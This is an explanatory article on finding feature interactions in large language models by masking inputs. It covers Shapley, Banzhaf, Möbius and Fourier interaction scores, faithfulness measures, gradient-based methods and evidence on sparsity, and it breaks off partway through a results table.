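# Feature interactions in large language models: how they are found, why they are often hierarchical, and how few model queries they need

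## What does it mean for parts of an input to interact?

A feature interaction occurs when the combined effect of several parts of an input on a model's output differs from the sum of their separate effects. The models here are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the parts are words, sentences or documents in a prompt. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which a sentiment classifier scores as positive. Masking "never" turns the score negative. The praise depends on "never" and "fails" appearing together, since neither word is a compliment on its own.

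People study interactions to learn why a model produced a particular output. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physician who relies on a language model for help with a diagnosis and then has to explain the decision to a patient. Asking the model for its reasons is of limited use because, as Kang and colleagues point out, its answer is another output with the same weaknesses as the original. The methods described here instead remove part of the input, run the model again, and record how the output changes. They do not need access to the model's internals, so they also work on closed commercial models if the interface returns something to measure.

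### Masks and scores

A feature is a unit of the input that an experimenter can mask, and the experimenter chooses what counts as a unit. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) split a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. They start with the coarse units and refine only the parts that turn out to matter. For images, the units are patches. Kang and colleagues cut a photograph into a six-by-eight grid.

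A mask keeps a set S of features and replaces each of the others with a placeholder. In "The sequel truly elevated the original", an example from Butler and colleagues, S = {1, 2, 5, 6} keeps "The sequel" and "the original" and replaces the two words between them. Each feature is either kept or replaced, so n features allow 2ⁿ masks, or 64 for this six-word sentence. A query is one run of the model on one masked input. Queries account for most of the computation in this field, and much of the research tries to reduce their number.

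To compare the runs, the experimenter records one number from each. The value function, f(S), assigns this number to each mask. For a classifier, the number is usually the logit of a class, which is the raw score the model computes before converting scores into probabilities.

When the model's output is text, it has to be converted to a number. A common method is to save the model's response to the full prompt and measure how probable that response is under each masked prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it, and the logarithms of the probabilities of the response's tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole response. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a recent attribution method for reasoning models, uses this sum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide it by the length of the response, which gives the same average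 that Kang and colleagues call negative log-perplexity. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, convert the response's probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), because a number confined between 0 and 1 is awkward to predict with a regression. None of these methods generates new text during the masked runs, so random sampling in those runs does not affect the score. If an interface returns only text, the experimenter has to have the model write a new response to each masked prompt and score its similarity to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some similarity measures led to explanations close to those from log-probabilities.

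These choices affect the results. Masking is supposed to show what the model does without a feature, but a feature can be removed in several ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sentences, Kang and colleagues replace text with a placeholder token and blur image patches, and other methods average over the values that the missing feature might have had. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that the value function is often the most consequential choice in attribution based on Shapley values, the kind described next. They also list inputs unlike anything in the training data among the known sources of failure, and a prompt with half of its words blanked out is plausibly such an input.

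### One score for each feature

The most popular explanations are marginal attributions, which give every feature one score and give combinations none. Behind them stands a simple approximation of the value function:

g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over all features i in S

Here φ₀ is a constant and φᵢ is the score of feature i. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing methods all had this additive form. The methods differ in how they assign the scores.

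SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that the features enter a fully masked input one at a time. Each one changes the output by some amount when it arrives, and the amount depends on which features are already there. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders of arrival:

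φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scores have all three of these properties: the constant and the scores sum to the output on the full input, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes its contributions larger. Computing the scores exactly requires running the model on all 2ⁿ masks. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on a sample of masks, giving the most weight to masks that keep almost all or almost none of the features.

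In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which draws random masked versions of an input, weights each by its closeness to the original, and fits a linear model that may use only a fixed number of features. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, which is meant to hold only near that input. They acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the original model is strongly non-linear even there, and suggested estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

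LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues run a model repeatedly with random sentences removed from its context, then fit LASSO to the results. In one of their examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which adopts the same procedure, explains that fewer runs than features can suffice because a response often relies on only a few of its sources.

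The Banzhaf value also averages the changes that a feature makes, but it gives every set of other features the same weight:

φᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Banzhaf values need not sum to the total. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) argue that this matters little when only the ranking matters. They also proved that, within a broad family of such averages that includes Shapley values, the Banzhaf value can withstand the most noise in f before a ranking flips. They studied the value of training examples, where the noise comes from random training runs. Fitting the additive formula to all 2ⁿ masks by ordinary least squares, with each mask counted equally, gives exactly the Banzhaf values as weights.

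### What the scores leave out

An invented example shows the problem. Hold the rest of "Her acting never fails to impress" fixed, so that "never" and "fails" are the only features, and suppose that a sentiment model gives these scores:

- f(neither) = 0
- f(never) = −1
- f(fails) = −2
- f(both) = +2

With two words there are two orders of arrival. If "never" comes first, it moves the score from 0 to −1, a change of −1. If it comes after "fails", it moves the score from −2 to +2, a change of +4. The average is +1.5. For "fails" the changes are −2 and +3, and the average is +0.5. The two Shapley values sum to 2, the score of the full sentence, as they must. (With only two features the Banzhaf values are the same.)

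Both words therefore get positive Shapley values, although each of them alone lowers the score. The values divide up the total correctly. But a different model, in which "never" adds 1.5 by itself, "fails" adds 0.5 by itself and the pair adds nothing further, would have the same Shapley values, so a reader who has only those two numbers cannot tell which model produced them.

What distinguishes the models is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for:

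f(both) − f(never) − f(fails) + f(neither) = 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5

For the other model, the same calculation gives 0. The number of features in an interaction is its order, or degree, so "never" and "fails" form an interaction of order two. Higher orders arise when an answer depends on more parts of the input. In HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Kang and colleagues looked for interactions of order three, because each question in their sample needed information from at most three sentences.

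When features do more together than the sum of their separate effects, the interaction is a synergy. When they do less, it is a redundancy, typically because they carry the same information. Kang and colleagues found both in a vision-language model that had described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. Patches showing the dog and patches showing the ball supported that description more strongly together than their separate effects would suggest, while patches showing different parts of the dog supported it less strongly together than their separate effects would suggest. The label "redundancy" can mislead, though, because the combined effect can also be less than the sum when one feature reverses another. Suppose "good" scores +2, "not" scores 0 and "not good" scores −2. The interaction is −4, which counts as a redundancy even though "not" reverses "good" rather than repeating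 it.

Redundancy can make marginal scores as misleading as synergy does. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) analyzes a cluster of k interchangeable training examples, any one of which supplies the whole benefit u. An example adds something only when all the others in the cluster are missing, so its Banzhaf value is u/2ᵏ⁻¹. In a cluster of ten, each example scores u/512, and a reader might discard all ten and lose the entire benefit. Shapley values are larger, at u/10 each, but they also do not show that nine of the ten are dispensable.

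Additive scores describe some inputs well. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a response about the weather in Antarctica depended mainly on two sentences of the context, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### Measuring the fit

Whether an explanation describes a model well is therefore something to measure. Any of these explanations can serve as a surrogate, a simple function g that predicts the model's output for a given mask. Its faithfulness is the share of the variance of the output over masks that it predicts:

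R² = 1 − Σ (g(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²

Both sums run over all masks, and f̄ is the average output. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that. A long prompt has too many masks (2ⁿ) to run them all, so researchers estimate R² from a random sample. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 masks for each input. Random masks keep about half of the features, so R² mostly measures prediction on heavily altered inputs. It may therefore be an unfair test of methods such as LIME, which aim to be accurate only near the original input.

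The table compares every true score in the invented example with the scores from two additive surrogates. Both surrogates use the weights 1.5 and 0.5, and they differ only in the constant, which is f(neither) = 0 for the Shapley surrogate and −1.25 for the least-squares one.

| Words kept | True score | Shapley surrogate | Least-squares surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| "never" | −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
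| "fails" | −2 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| R² | | −0.43 | 0.29 |

The Shapley surrogate is exact when both words are present or both are absent, but its errors when only one is present are so large that predicting the average score every time would be more accurate. The best additive surrogate for these four scores, found by least squares, still misses about 70% of the variance. Adding a term of +5 when both words are present makes a perfect fit possible, with −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and a constant of 0. The size of the gap on real prompts has to be measured.

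An obvious fix is to score combinations as well as single features, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, as AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) explains. Among 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, and 79,375,495 sets of one to five features. Existing rules for scoring interactions, such as Faith-Shap, enumerate every set up to a chosen size, and Butler and colleagues report that a general framework for computing them does not scale past about 20 features, which form only 21,699 sets of one to five. The direct calculation used above for "never" and "fails" takes four queries for a pair and 32 for a set of five. Doing it for every set of up to five among 100 features would take 79,375,496 queries, one for each set and one with everything masked. At ten queries a second, that is about three months for a single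 prompt.

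## How can a model's output be divided among interactions?

The joint effect of "never" and "fails" was 5 with the rest of the sentence left in place. With the rest masked, the same calculation might give another number, because an interaction can depend on its context, meaning the other features that the mask keeps. The general form of the calculation is the discrete derivative. For a set S of features and a context T that contains none of them:

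Δ_S f(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · f(T ∪ L), over all subsets L of S

The derivative of a single feature is the change in the output when that feature is added to T. For a pair, it is how much the presence of one feature changes the effect of adding the other. The calculation is the one used for "never" and "fails", with the features in T kept throughout. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) builds the derivatives of larger sets in the same way, each as the difference between two derivatives of a smaller set.

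Suppose a model can answer a question only if it sees three particular sentences, so that f is 1 when the mask keeps all three and 0 otherwise. Any two of these sentences have a joint effect of 1 when the third is present and 0 when it is absent. In a prompt with 100 features, each pair has 2⁹⁸ contexts, and an explanation has to summarize the pair's joint effects across all of them in one number. The methods below differ mainly in how they compute that number.

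### AND effects: the Möbius transform

The simplest choice is to use only the context in which everything else is masked. This gives the Möbius coefficient of S, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(T), over all subsets T of S

It is the part of the output that appears only when all members of S are present and that no smaller set accounts for, in other words an AND effect. The inverse is a plain sum. To get the output for a mask, add up the coefficients of every set that the mask keeps whole:

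f(S) = Σ m(T), over all subsets T of S

In the invented example, the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 5 for the pair. They add up to 2, the model's output when both words are present. Any value function has exactly one decomposition of this kind, which turns its 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ coefficients without losing information.

In the three-sentence example, the triple has a coefficient of 1 and every other set has 0. Redundancy produces many more nonzero coefficients. Suppose that any one of ten sentences is enough to answer a question, so that f is 1 unless all ten are missing. Each sentence then has a coefficient of 1, which counts the same benefit ten times. Every pair has −1 to correct for that, every triple has +1 because the pairs subtract too much, and the signs keep alternating through all 1,023 non-empty sets. Butler and colleagues derive a formula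 for an index built on OR effects instead, and it has only one nonzero score for this model, so whether a model looks simple can depend on the patterns used to describe it.

Another practical drawback is that the Möbius coefficient of a pair is computed from four model runs in which every other feature is masked. In a long prompt, those four inputs are almost blank, and the model's behaviour on them may be weak evidence of how it handles the real prompt.

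### XOR effects: the Fourier transform

The Fourier transform uses every mask for every coefficient:

F(T) = (1 / 2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · f(S), over all masks S

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T), over all sets T

The factor (−1)^|S ∩ T| is +1 when the mask keeps an even number of the features in T and −1 when it keeps an odd number. F(T) measures how closely the output follows this parity (XOR) pattern. For the pair in the example, the four outputs 0, −1, −2 and 2 get the signs +, −, − and +, so F is (0 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 5/4.

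| Set | Output f | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 | −3/4 |
| "fails" | −2 | −2 | −1/4 |
| both | 2 | 5 | 5/4 |

The average output is 1 when the mask keeps both words or neither, and −1.5 when it keeps exactly one. The difference, 2.5, is twice the pair's coefficient. A single feature's coefficient is negative when keeping the feature raises the output on average, because its pattern is −1 when the feature is present. Keeping "never" raises the output by 1.5 on average, which is the word's Banzhaf value, so its coefficient is −3/4.

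The parity patterns are orthonormal. Multiply two different patterns together and average over all masks, and the result is 0. Do the same with a pattern and itself, and the result is 1. Parseval's identity follows:

(1 / 2ⁿ) · Σ f(S)² = Σ F(T)²

In the example, both sides equal 9/4. The coefficient of the empty set is the average output, so subtracting its square leaves the variance, 35/16. The pair contributes 25/16 of that, or 71%. The best additive surrogate missed this part of the variance because no surrogate that scores features one at a time can capture any of it.

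By the same identity, a surrogate's average squared error over all masks equals the sum of the squared errors in its Fourier coefficients. If an explanation may use only k patterns, keeping the k coefficients largest in magnitude therefore gives the highest possible R². For this reason, methods that look for a few important interactions often use this transform.

Nothing similar holds for Möbius coefficients. In the example of the ten interchangeable sentences, 1,023 of them have magnitude 1, even though the output is the same for all but one of the 1,024 masks. In the Fourier transform, the empty set's coefficient is the average output, 1023/1024, and every other coefficient is −1/1024, so the model looks almost constant. That is accurate for random masks, which rarely remove all ten sentences. But someone who wants to know where the answer came from would learn more from a description of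 the output as an OR of the ten sentences.

Converting between the transforms turns one effect into many. An AND of three features with coefficient 1 becomes eight Fourier coefficients of size 1/8, one for each subset of the three features, including the empty set. In general, an AND of d features becomes 2ᵈ Fourier coefficients, and an XOR of d features becomes AND effects on every subset of those features. A model with few interactions, all of low order, can still have a short description in both transforms.

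### Noise

Suppose each measured output contains an independent error with standard deviation σ. The Möbius coefficient of s features adds and subtracts 2ˢ outputs, so its error has a standard deviation of 2^(s/2) · σ, which is 2σ for a pair and 5.7σ for a set of five. A Fourier coefficient averages 2ⁿ outputs, so the standard deviation of its error is only σ / 2^(n/2).

The Möbius and Fourier coefficients are on different scales, so a fair comparison sets each one against its own error. Suppose a ten-word sentence has one AND effect of 5 between two words, and σ is 1. The pair's Möbius coefficient is 5 with an error of about 2, and its Fourier coefficient is 1.25 with an error of about 0.03. Running all 1,024 masks doesn't reduce the Möbius error, because the Möbius formula uses only four of the results for this pair.

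The errors need not be random. When a method looks for a few large coefficients, the thousands of small ones it ignores act like noise. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which exploited sparsity under the Möbius transform, fails in practice because the transform amplifies noise. They estimate Fourier coefficients instead and convert them to AND effects afterwards. The conversion is

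m(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), over all sets T that contain S

The factor of 2^|S| brings back some of the amplification. For example, an error of 0.01 in the Fourier coefficient of a set of five becomes an error of 0.32 in its Möbius coefficient. The benefit comes from having few terms in the sum. If the surrogate has only a hundred nonzero Fourier coefficients, the others add no error to the sum.

### Indices that average over contexts

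An interaction index turns a value function into scores for sets of features. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write a large family of indices as weighted sums of discrete derivatives:

φ(S) = Σ w(T) · Δ_S f(T), over all contexts T

The Banzhaf interaction index gives all 2^(n−|S|) contexts the same weight. It measures how strongly the features in S interact when about half of the other features, chosen at random, are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every size of context the same total weight and splits that weight equally among the contexts of that size, so nearly full and nearly empty prompts count for much more than in the Banzhaf index. It suits someone who already uses Shapley values and wants to score pairs the same way, because for single features the index is the Shapley value. Putting all the weight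 on the empty context gives the Möbius coefficient.

Three other indices require choosing a maximum order d in advance, and their scores depend on that choice. The Shapley-Taylor index gives every set smaller than d its Möbius coefficient. It divides the Möbius coefficient of each set larger than d equally among that set's subsets of size d. The index is meant to divide up the whole output while keeping the effects of single features free of interactions.

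Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf treat the scores as the weights of a surrogate. They look for the function

g(S) = Σ φ(T), over all subsets T of S with at most d members

that comes closest to f. Faith-Banzhaf minimizes the squared error with every mask counted equally, so by construction it has the highest R² of any explanation up to order d. Faith-Shap extends the weighted regression behind KernelSHAP, which emphasizes masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing, and it also requires g to be exact on the full input and on the fully masked one. It is the better choice when the explanation must add up to the actual output. With d = 1, the two methods give the Banzhaf and Shapley values.

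The three sentences that are useful only together show how far the indices can differ. The table lists the scores each index gives when an explanation can include single sentences and pairs but not the triple.

| Index, with d = 2 | Each sentence | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.25 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
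| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 |

All the calculations are exact and describe the same model, but a single sentence's score ranges from −1/4 to 1/3 depending on the method. Some scores are negative, even though a sentence never lowers the output, because they offset pair scores that would otherwise make the predicted output too high when only two sentences are present. Used as surrogates for the model, the Shapley-Taylor scores reach an R² of 0.62, Faith-Shap 0.81 and Faith-Banzhaf 0.86.

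The indices disagree because the table has no entry for the triple. If d were 3, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf would all give the triple a score of 1 and everything else 0. For any model without interactions above order d, these three indices agree with each other and with the Möbius coefficients. A large gap between them on a real prompt is therefore a sign of interactions above order d. Even with d = 3, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices would still give each sentence 1/3 and 1/4, respectively, because their scores for small sets always include a share of the interactions in larger sets.

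### The axioms behind the indices

Shapley values owe much of their appeal to a uniqueness proof, and several indices are attempts to carry that proof over to interactions. Tsai and colleagues start from four axioms:

- Linearity: the scores of a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: features that the model treats identically get identical scores, alone and in combination with others.
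- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output scores zero, and so does every set that contains it.
- Efficiency: all the scores together add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output on the fully masked one.

When each feature gets one score, only Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. When pairs get scores as well, the axioms no longer determine a unique set of scores. In the table, the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores each add up to 1, and both methods treat the sentences alike, but every score differs between the two methods.

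Uniqueness therefore requires another assumption. Under the recursive axiom, a pair's score equals one feature's score when the other is always present, minus its score when the other is always absent. Sentence 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2 when sentence 2 is always present, because it shares the credit with sentence 3, and a value of 0 when sentence 2 is always absent, so the pair must score 1/2. Once the scores of single features are known, the axiom determines all higher-order scores. It gives the Shapley interaction index if the single-feature scores are Shapley values, and the Banzhaf interaction index if they are Banzhaf values. The scores are then generally not efficient. Shapley values already add up to the whole output, so adding pair scores that do not cancel out makes the total differ from the output.

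Shapley-Taylor keeps efficiency and adds an axiom that assigns the effects of larger sets only to sets of size d. Tsai and colleagues object that this inflates the top-order scores at the expense of the lower-order ones, and they consider both extra axioms less natural than the original four. They instead require the scores to be the best fit to the value function under some weighting of the masks. Faith-Shap is the only index that meets this requirement and the four axioms. Faith-Banzhaf replaces efficiency with a condition about merging two features into one.

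The proofs do not show that one index is right, because each index rests on assumptions, and best fit is one of them. A reader who wants each score to describe a sentence by itself may well prefer Shapley-Taylor's 0 to Faith-Shap's −1/6. The case for the faithful indices is stronger when the goal is to predict what the model does with parts of the prompt missing, since they are defined by how accurately they predict this.

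Even the two faithful indices can differ widely. On HotpotQA questions with 8 to 15 sentences, Kang and colleagues measured an average R² of 0.63 for Faith-Banzhaf and −19.14 for Faith-Shap, both limited to pairs. The test favours Faith-Banzhaf, which minimizes the error that R² measures. Still, guessing the average would have predicted the effect of removing half of the sentences far better than those Faith-Shap scores did.

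### From Fourier coefficients to any index

The choice of index does not have to come before the model runs. Kang and colleagues derive formulas that compute all of these indices from the Fourier coefficients, and the formulas need no further queries. The simplest is the Banzhaf interaction index, which is a single rescaled coefficient:

Banzhaf interaction index of S = (−2)^|S| · F(S)

For "never" and "fails" this gives 4 · 5/4 = 5. Faith-Banzhaf uses the same sum as the Möbius coefficient but stops at order d:

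Faith-Banzhaf score of S = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), over all sets T that contain S and have at most d members

The formula for the Shapley value explains a puzzle from the invented example:

Shapley value of i = −2 · Σ F(T) / |T|, over all sets T of odd size that contain i

Only sets of odd size contribute to Shapley values. The pair's coefficient of 5/4 therefore cancels out, and "never" gets −2 · (−3/4) = 1.5 from its own coefficient. The purely additive model with the same Shapley values has the same two single-feature coefficients, but its coefficient for the pair is 0. Any interaction of order two or four would also cancel out, however large. A parity pattern on three features can affect Shapley values, but it is divided among the three features, so the values don't show that it was joint.

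Fourier patterns can also be fitted directly. Kang and colleagues found that a LASSO regression on XOR patterns up to a fixed order usually predicts outputs better than Faith-Banzhaf or Faith-Shap, whose regressions use AND patterns. AND and XOR patterns up to the same order can express exactly the same functions, so without a penalty, and with equal weights on the masks, both regressions would make identical predictions. The advantage presumably comes from the penalty, which favours small coefficients, because the size of the coefficients depends on which patterns are used to express the function.

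### What it costs to list every set

As with Shapley values, exact scores require running the model on all 2ⁿ masks. That takes about a million runs for 20 features, 34 million for 25, and over a billion for 30. Thies and colleagues evaluated every mask for at most 25 features in their experiments.

Sampling and regression can reduce the number of runs but not the number of scores. There are n! / (d! (n − d)!) sets of d features, a number that grows on the order of nᵈ when n is much larger than d. Going from 100 features to 200 multiplies the number of pairs by about 4 and the number of sets of five by about 34. A regression with one unknown per set normally needs at least as many runs as unknowns, unless most of the unknowns can be assumed to be zero. The computation grows even faster. According to Thies and colleagues, ordinary least squares takes time proportional to n²ᵈ for each run in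 the sample.

The often-quoted limit of about 20 features is thus a limit on the number of features, n, and the maximum interaction order, d, together. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, the faithful indices could be computed for pairs with up to 63 features, for triples with up to 31, and for sets of four with only up to 15. The Shapley-Taylor index was harder to compute, and its computation did not finish within thirty minutes on either of their two question-answering datasets.

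The combination that matters for documents, many features with a few interactions of order three to five, was therefore out of reach.

### Using gradients instead of masks

When the model's internals are available, derivatives can replace some of the masked runs. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and those numbers can change gradually, whereas a mask can only keep a word or remove it. The starting point is Integrated Gradients, a marginal attribution method that moves the input in a straight line from a baseline b, such as a blank input, to the actual input x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

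IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee introduced, applies this procedure twice. The first pass gives feature i a score, and the second divides that score among all the features. For two different features the result depends on the mixed second derivative, the continuous counterpart of the discrete derivative of a pair:

IHᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (b + st(x − b)) ds dt

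The two words in the example can be represented by variables u ("never") and v ("fails") that range from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The function f(u, v) = −u − 2v + 5uv matches all four outputs, and its mixed derivative is 5 everywhere. Integrated Gradients gives "never" a score of 1.5 and "fails" a score of 0.5, the same as their Shapley values. Integrated Hessians then splits the 1.5 into 5/4 from the interaction between the words and 1/4 from "never" itself. It splits the 0.5 into 5/4 from the interaction and −3/4 from "fails" itself.

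The four parts add up to 2, but the individual ones are wrong. "Never" alone lowers the score by 1, but here its own effect is positive. Half of the interaction has leaked into the two individual terms, because the second pass varies both features together. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) identifies this leakage as a general flaw of methods that apply an attribution to its own output. It also shows the leakage in a small transformer that adds integers, where Integrated Hessians gives a minus sign its own effect even though the sign means nothing without a number after it.

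Second derivatives also cause practical problems. They are zero almost everywhere in networks built from ReLU units, which are linear on either side of a kink, so the interactions vanish unless someone changes the architecture. They also take a great deal of computation on large inputs.

Integrated Hessians does not score interactions among more than two features. Pair scores alone cannot distinguish a term such as x₁x₂x₃ from three separate pairs, the same difficulty that the three sentences posed for indices with d = 2. In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) treat attribution as an operation that turns one function into another, so it can be applied repeatedly. Applying it twice reproduces Integrated Hessians, and applying it three times gives scores for triples. Summing higher-order scores over one index gives the scores of the order below. They tested the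 method by fitting a statistical model to 500 noisy samples from the function 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈, and recovered the interactions, including both triples.

Their other test used a model of Taipei house prices with six features, so the method is still untested on language models. The growth in the number of sets also remains a problem. A complete table of third-order scores for n features has n³ entries, so 100 features require a million scores, each an integral over third derivatives.

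Baniecki and colleagues avoid second derivatives by going back to masking features, but they measure how the explanation changes instead of the output. To find out how "fails" affects the score of "never", they keep "never", mask the other features in every combination, and run an ordinary attribution method each time. The score of "never" becomes the value function of a new game, and the Shapley value of "fails" in that game is the meta-attribution from "fails" to "never". If the attribution method is itself the Shapley value, "never" scores −1 alone and 1.5 with "fails" present. The meta-attribution is the difference, 2.5, and the effect of "never" itself stays at −1. The meta-attribution from "never" to "fails" is also 2.5, and the two sum to 5, the Shapley-Taylor score of the pair. The paper proves that this equality always holds.

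Other attribution methods can give different values in the two directions. AttnLRP, for instance, passes a model's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the tokens. When Baniecki and colleagues applied AttnLRP to Google's Gemma 3, they found that the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", while "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". Such an asymmetry depends on the attribution method, not only on the model. For the function x₁ + x₁x₂², Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two directions, while Integrated Gradients splits it one to two.

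Meta-attributions cover interactions between pairs of features, with some extensions to triples in models that match images with text. They require the same access to the model as the attribution method they use. Shapley values require only outputs on masked inputs, while AttnLRP requires the model's weights. The computation is exact for fewer than 20 features and relies on sampling for 20 or more.

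The best quantitative evidence comes from image-text models. Baniecki and colleagues arranged four labelled pictures in a grid and measured the share of an explanation's weight that connected each word to the correct picture, where chance is 0.25. For CLIP, a widely used image-text model, an attention-based attribution scored 0.25 and its meta-attribution scored 0.90. This comparison overstates the gain, because an attribution that produces one map for the whole caption cannot distinguish between the words. Two existing methods that score word-image pairs reached 0.79 and 0.86. For language models, Baniecki and colleagues provide a small set of prompts with hand-labelled word pairs, and they acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness.

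## Are the interactions in language models sparse?

If a few hundred sets of features account for nearly all of a model's behavior under masking, an algorithm can look for those sets and skip the rest. The interactions are then sparse, meaning that all but a few coefficients are close to zero. Sparsity often comes with low order, which means that the large coefficients belong to small sets. It matters whether real models have these properties, because algorithms can depend on them. Kang and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

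Researchers have looked for sparsity in two ways. Some choose about ten words and run the model on every mask. Others take whole documents and estimate the coefficients from a sample of masks.

### Ten words at a time

Most of the complete measurements come from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset and chose ten words in each as features. For each sentence, they computed all 1,024 Möbius coefficients for three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and counted those at least 5% as large as the largest. The average count per sentence was 29 for OPT-1.3B, 30 for Aquila-7B and 51 for LLaMA-7B. The count varied widely between sentences, and for OPT-1.3B its standard deviation (52) was larger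 than the average.

Even if few coefficients exceed the threshold, the rest could still matter together. If about 970 of them were just below the threshold and had the same sign, they would add up to nearly 50 times the largest coefficient. Such a large sum is unlikely, because Ren and colleagues report that most of the coefficients below the threshold shrink roughly exponentially. A more direct test is to rebuild the model's outputs using only the coefficients above the threshold.

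The group calls success on this test universal matching, meaning that a few interactions reproduce the output on all 2ⁿ masks. The full set of interactions always reproduces the output exactly, because the Möbius transform has an exact inverse. This is true of any function, even a table of random numbers, so it is not evidence about language models. The evidence that a few interactions are enough comes from measurement. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions came close to matching the outputs on all masks of a multiple-choice question. Their example question has 13 words including the answer options, which allows 16,384 interactions of the kind they use, so 3% would still be about 490.

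Those interactions include ORs as well as ANDs. An OR interaction adds its effect when the mask keeps at least one of its features. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the roles of kept and masked features swapped. Including ORs reduces the number of effects needed for the ten interchangeable sentences from 1,023 to one.

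Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, begin by splitting the value function in two:

f(S) = f_and(S) + f_or(S)

They compute AND coefficients from the first part and OR coefficients from the second. Any split that adds up to f is valid, so they choose the one that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients, the same penalty that LASSO uses. To absorb noise, they also let each output shift by at most 1% of the difference between the outputs on the full and the fully masked input. They report 50 to 150 interactions per prompt for open models with up to about 14 billion parameters.

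That number is low partly because of the fitting procedure, which has about 2,000 coefficients to reproduce 1,024 outputs. Many sets of coefficients therefore fit perfectly, and the procedure searches for a sparse one. Even for random outputs, it could find a solution with no more than about 1,000 nonzero coefficients. The reported 50 to 150 is far lower, but it excludes coefficients below a threshold.

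A more serious limitation is the small number of features. Lou and colleagues also vary only ten words per prompt, which takes 1,024 runs, and they used 20 prompts from each of two datasets. The remaining words stay in place in every run, so an AND effect of three words looks like a pair if one of the three is outside the chosen ten. Testing only ten words also doesn't show how the number of interactions grows with the number of words. Thirty out of 1,024 is about 3%. With 20 words, there would still be 30 interactions if the count stayed the same, but more than 30,000 if the percentage did.

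### Whole documents

Kang and colleagues studied much longer inputs with SPEX, which searches a sample of masked outputs for large Fourier coefficients and builds a surrogate from the ones it finds. They applied it to movie reviews scored by DistilBERT, a small language model, with 20 reviews in each length range. The table gives averages for some of these ranges, with the R² of an additive surrogate in the last column.

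| Words in review | Fourier coefficients found | R² of SPEX | R² of additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
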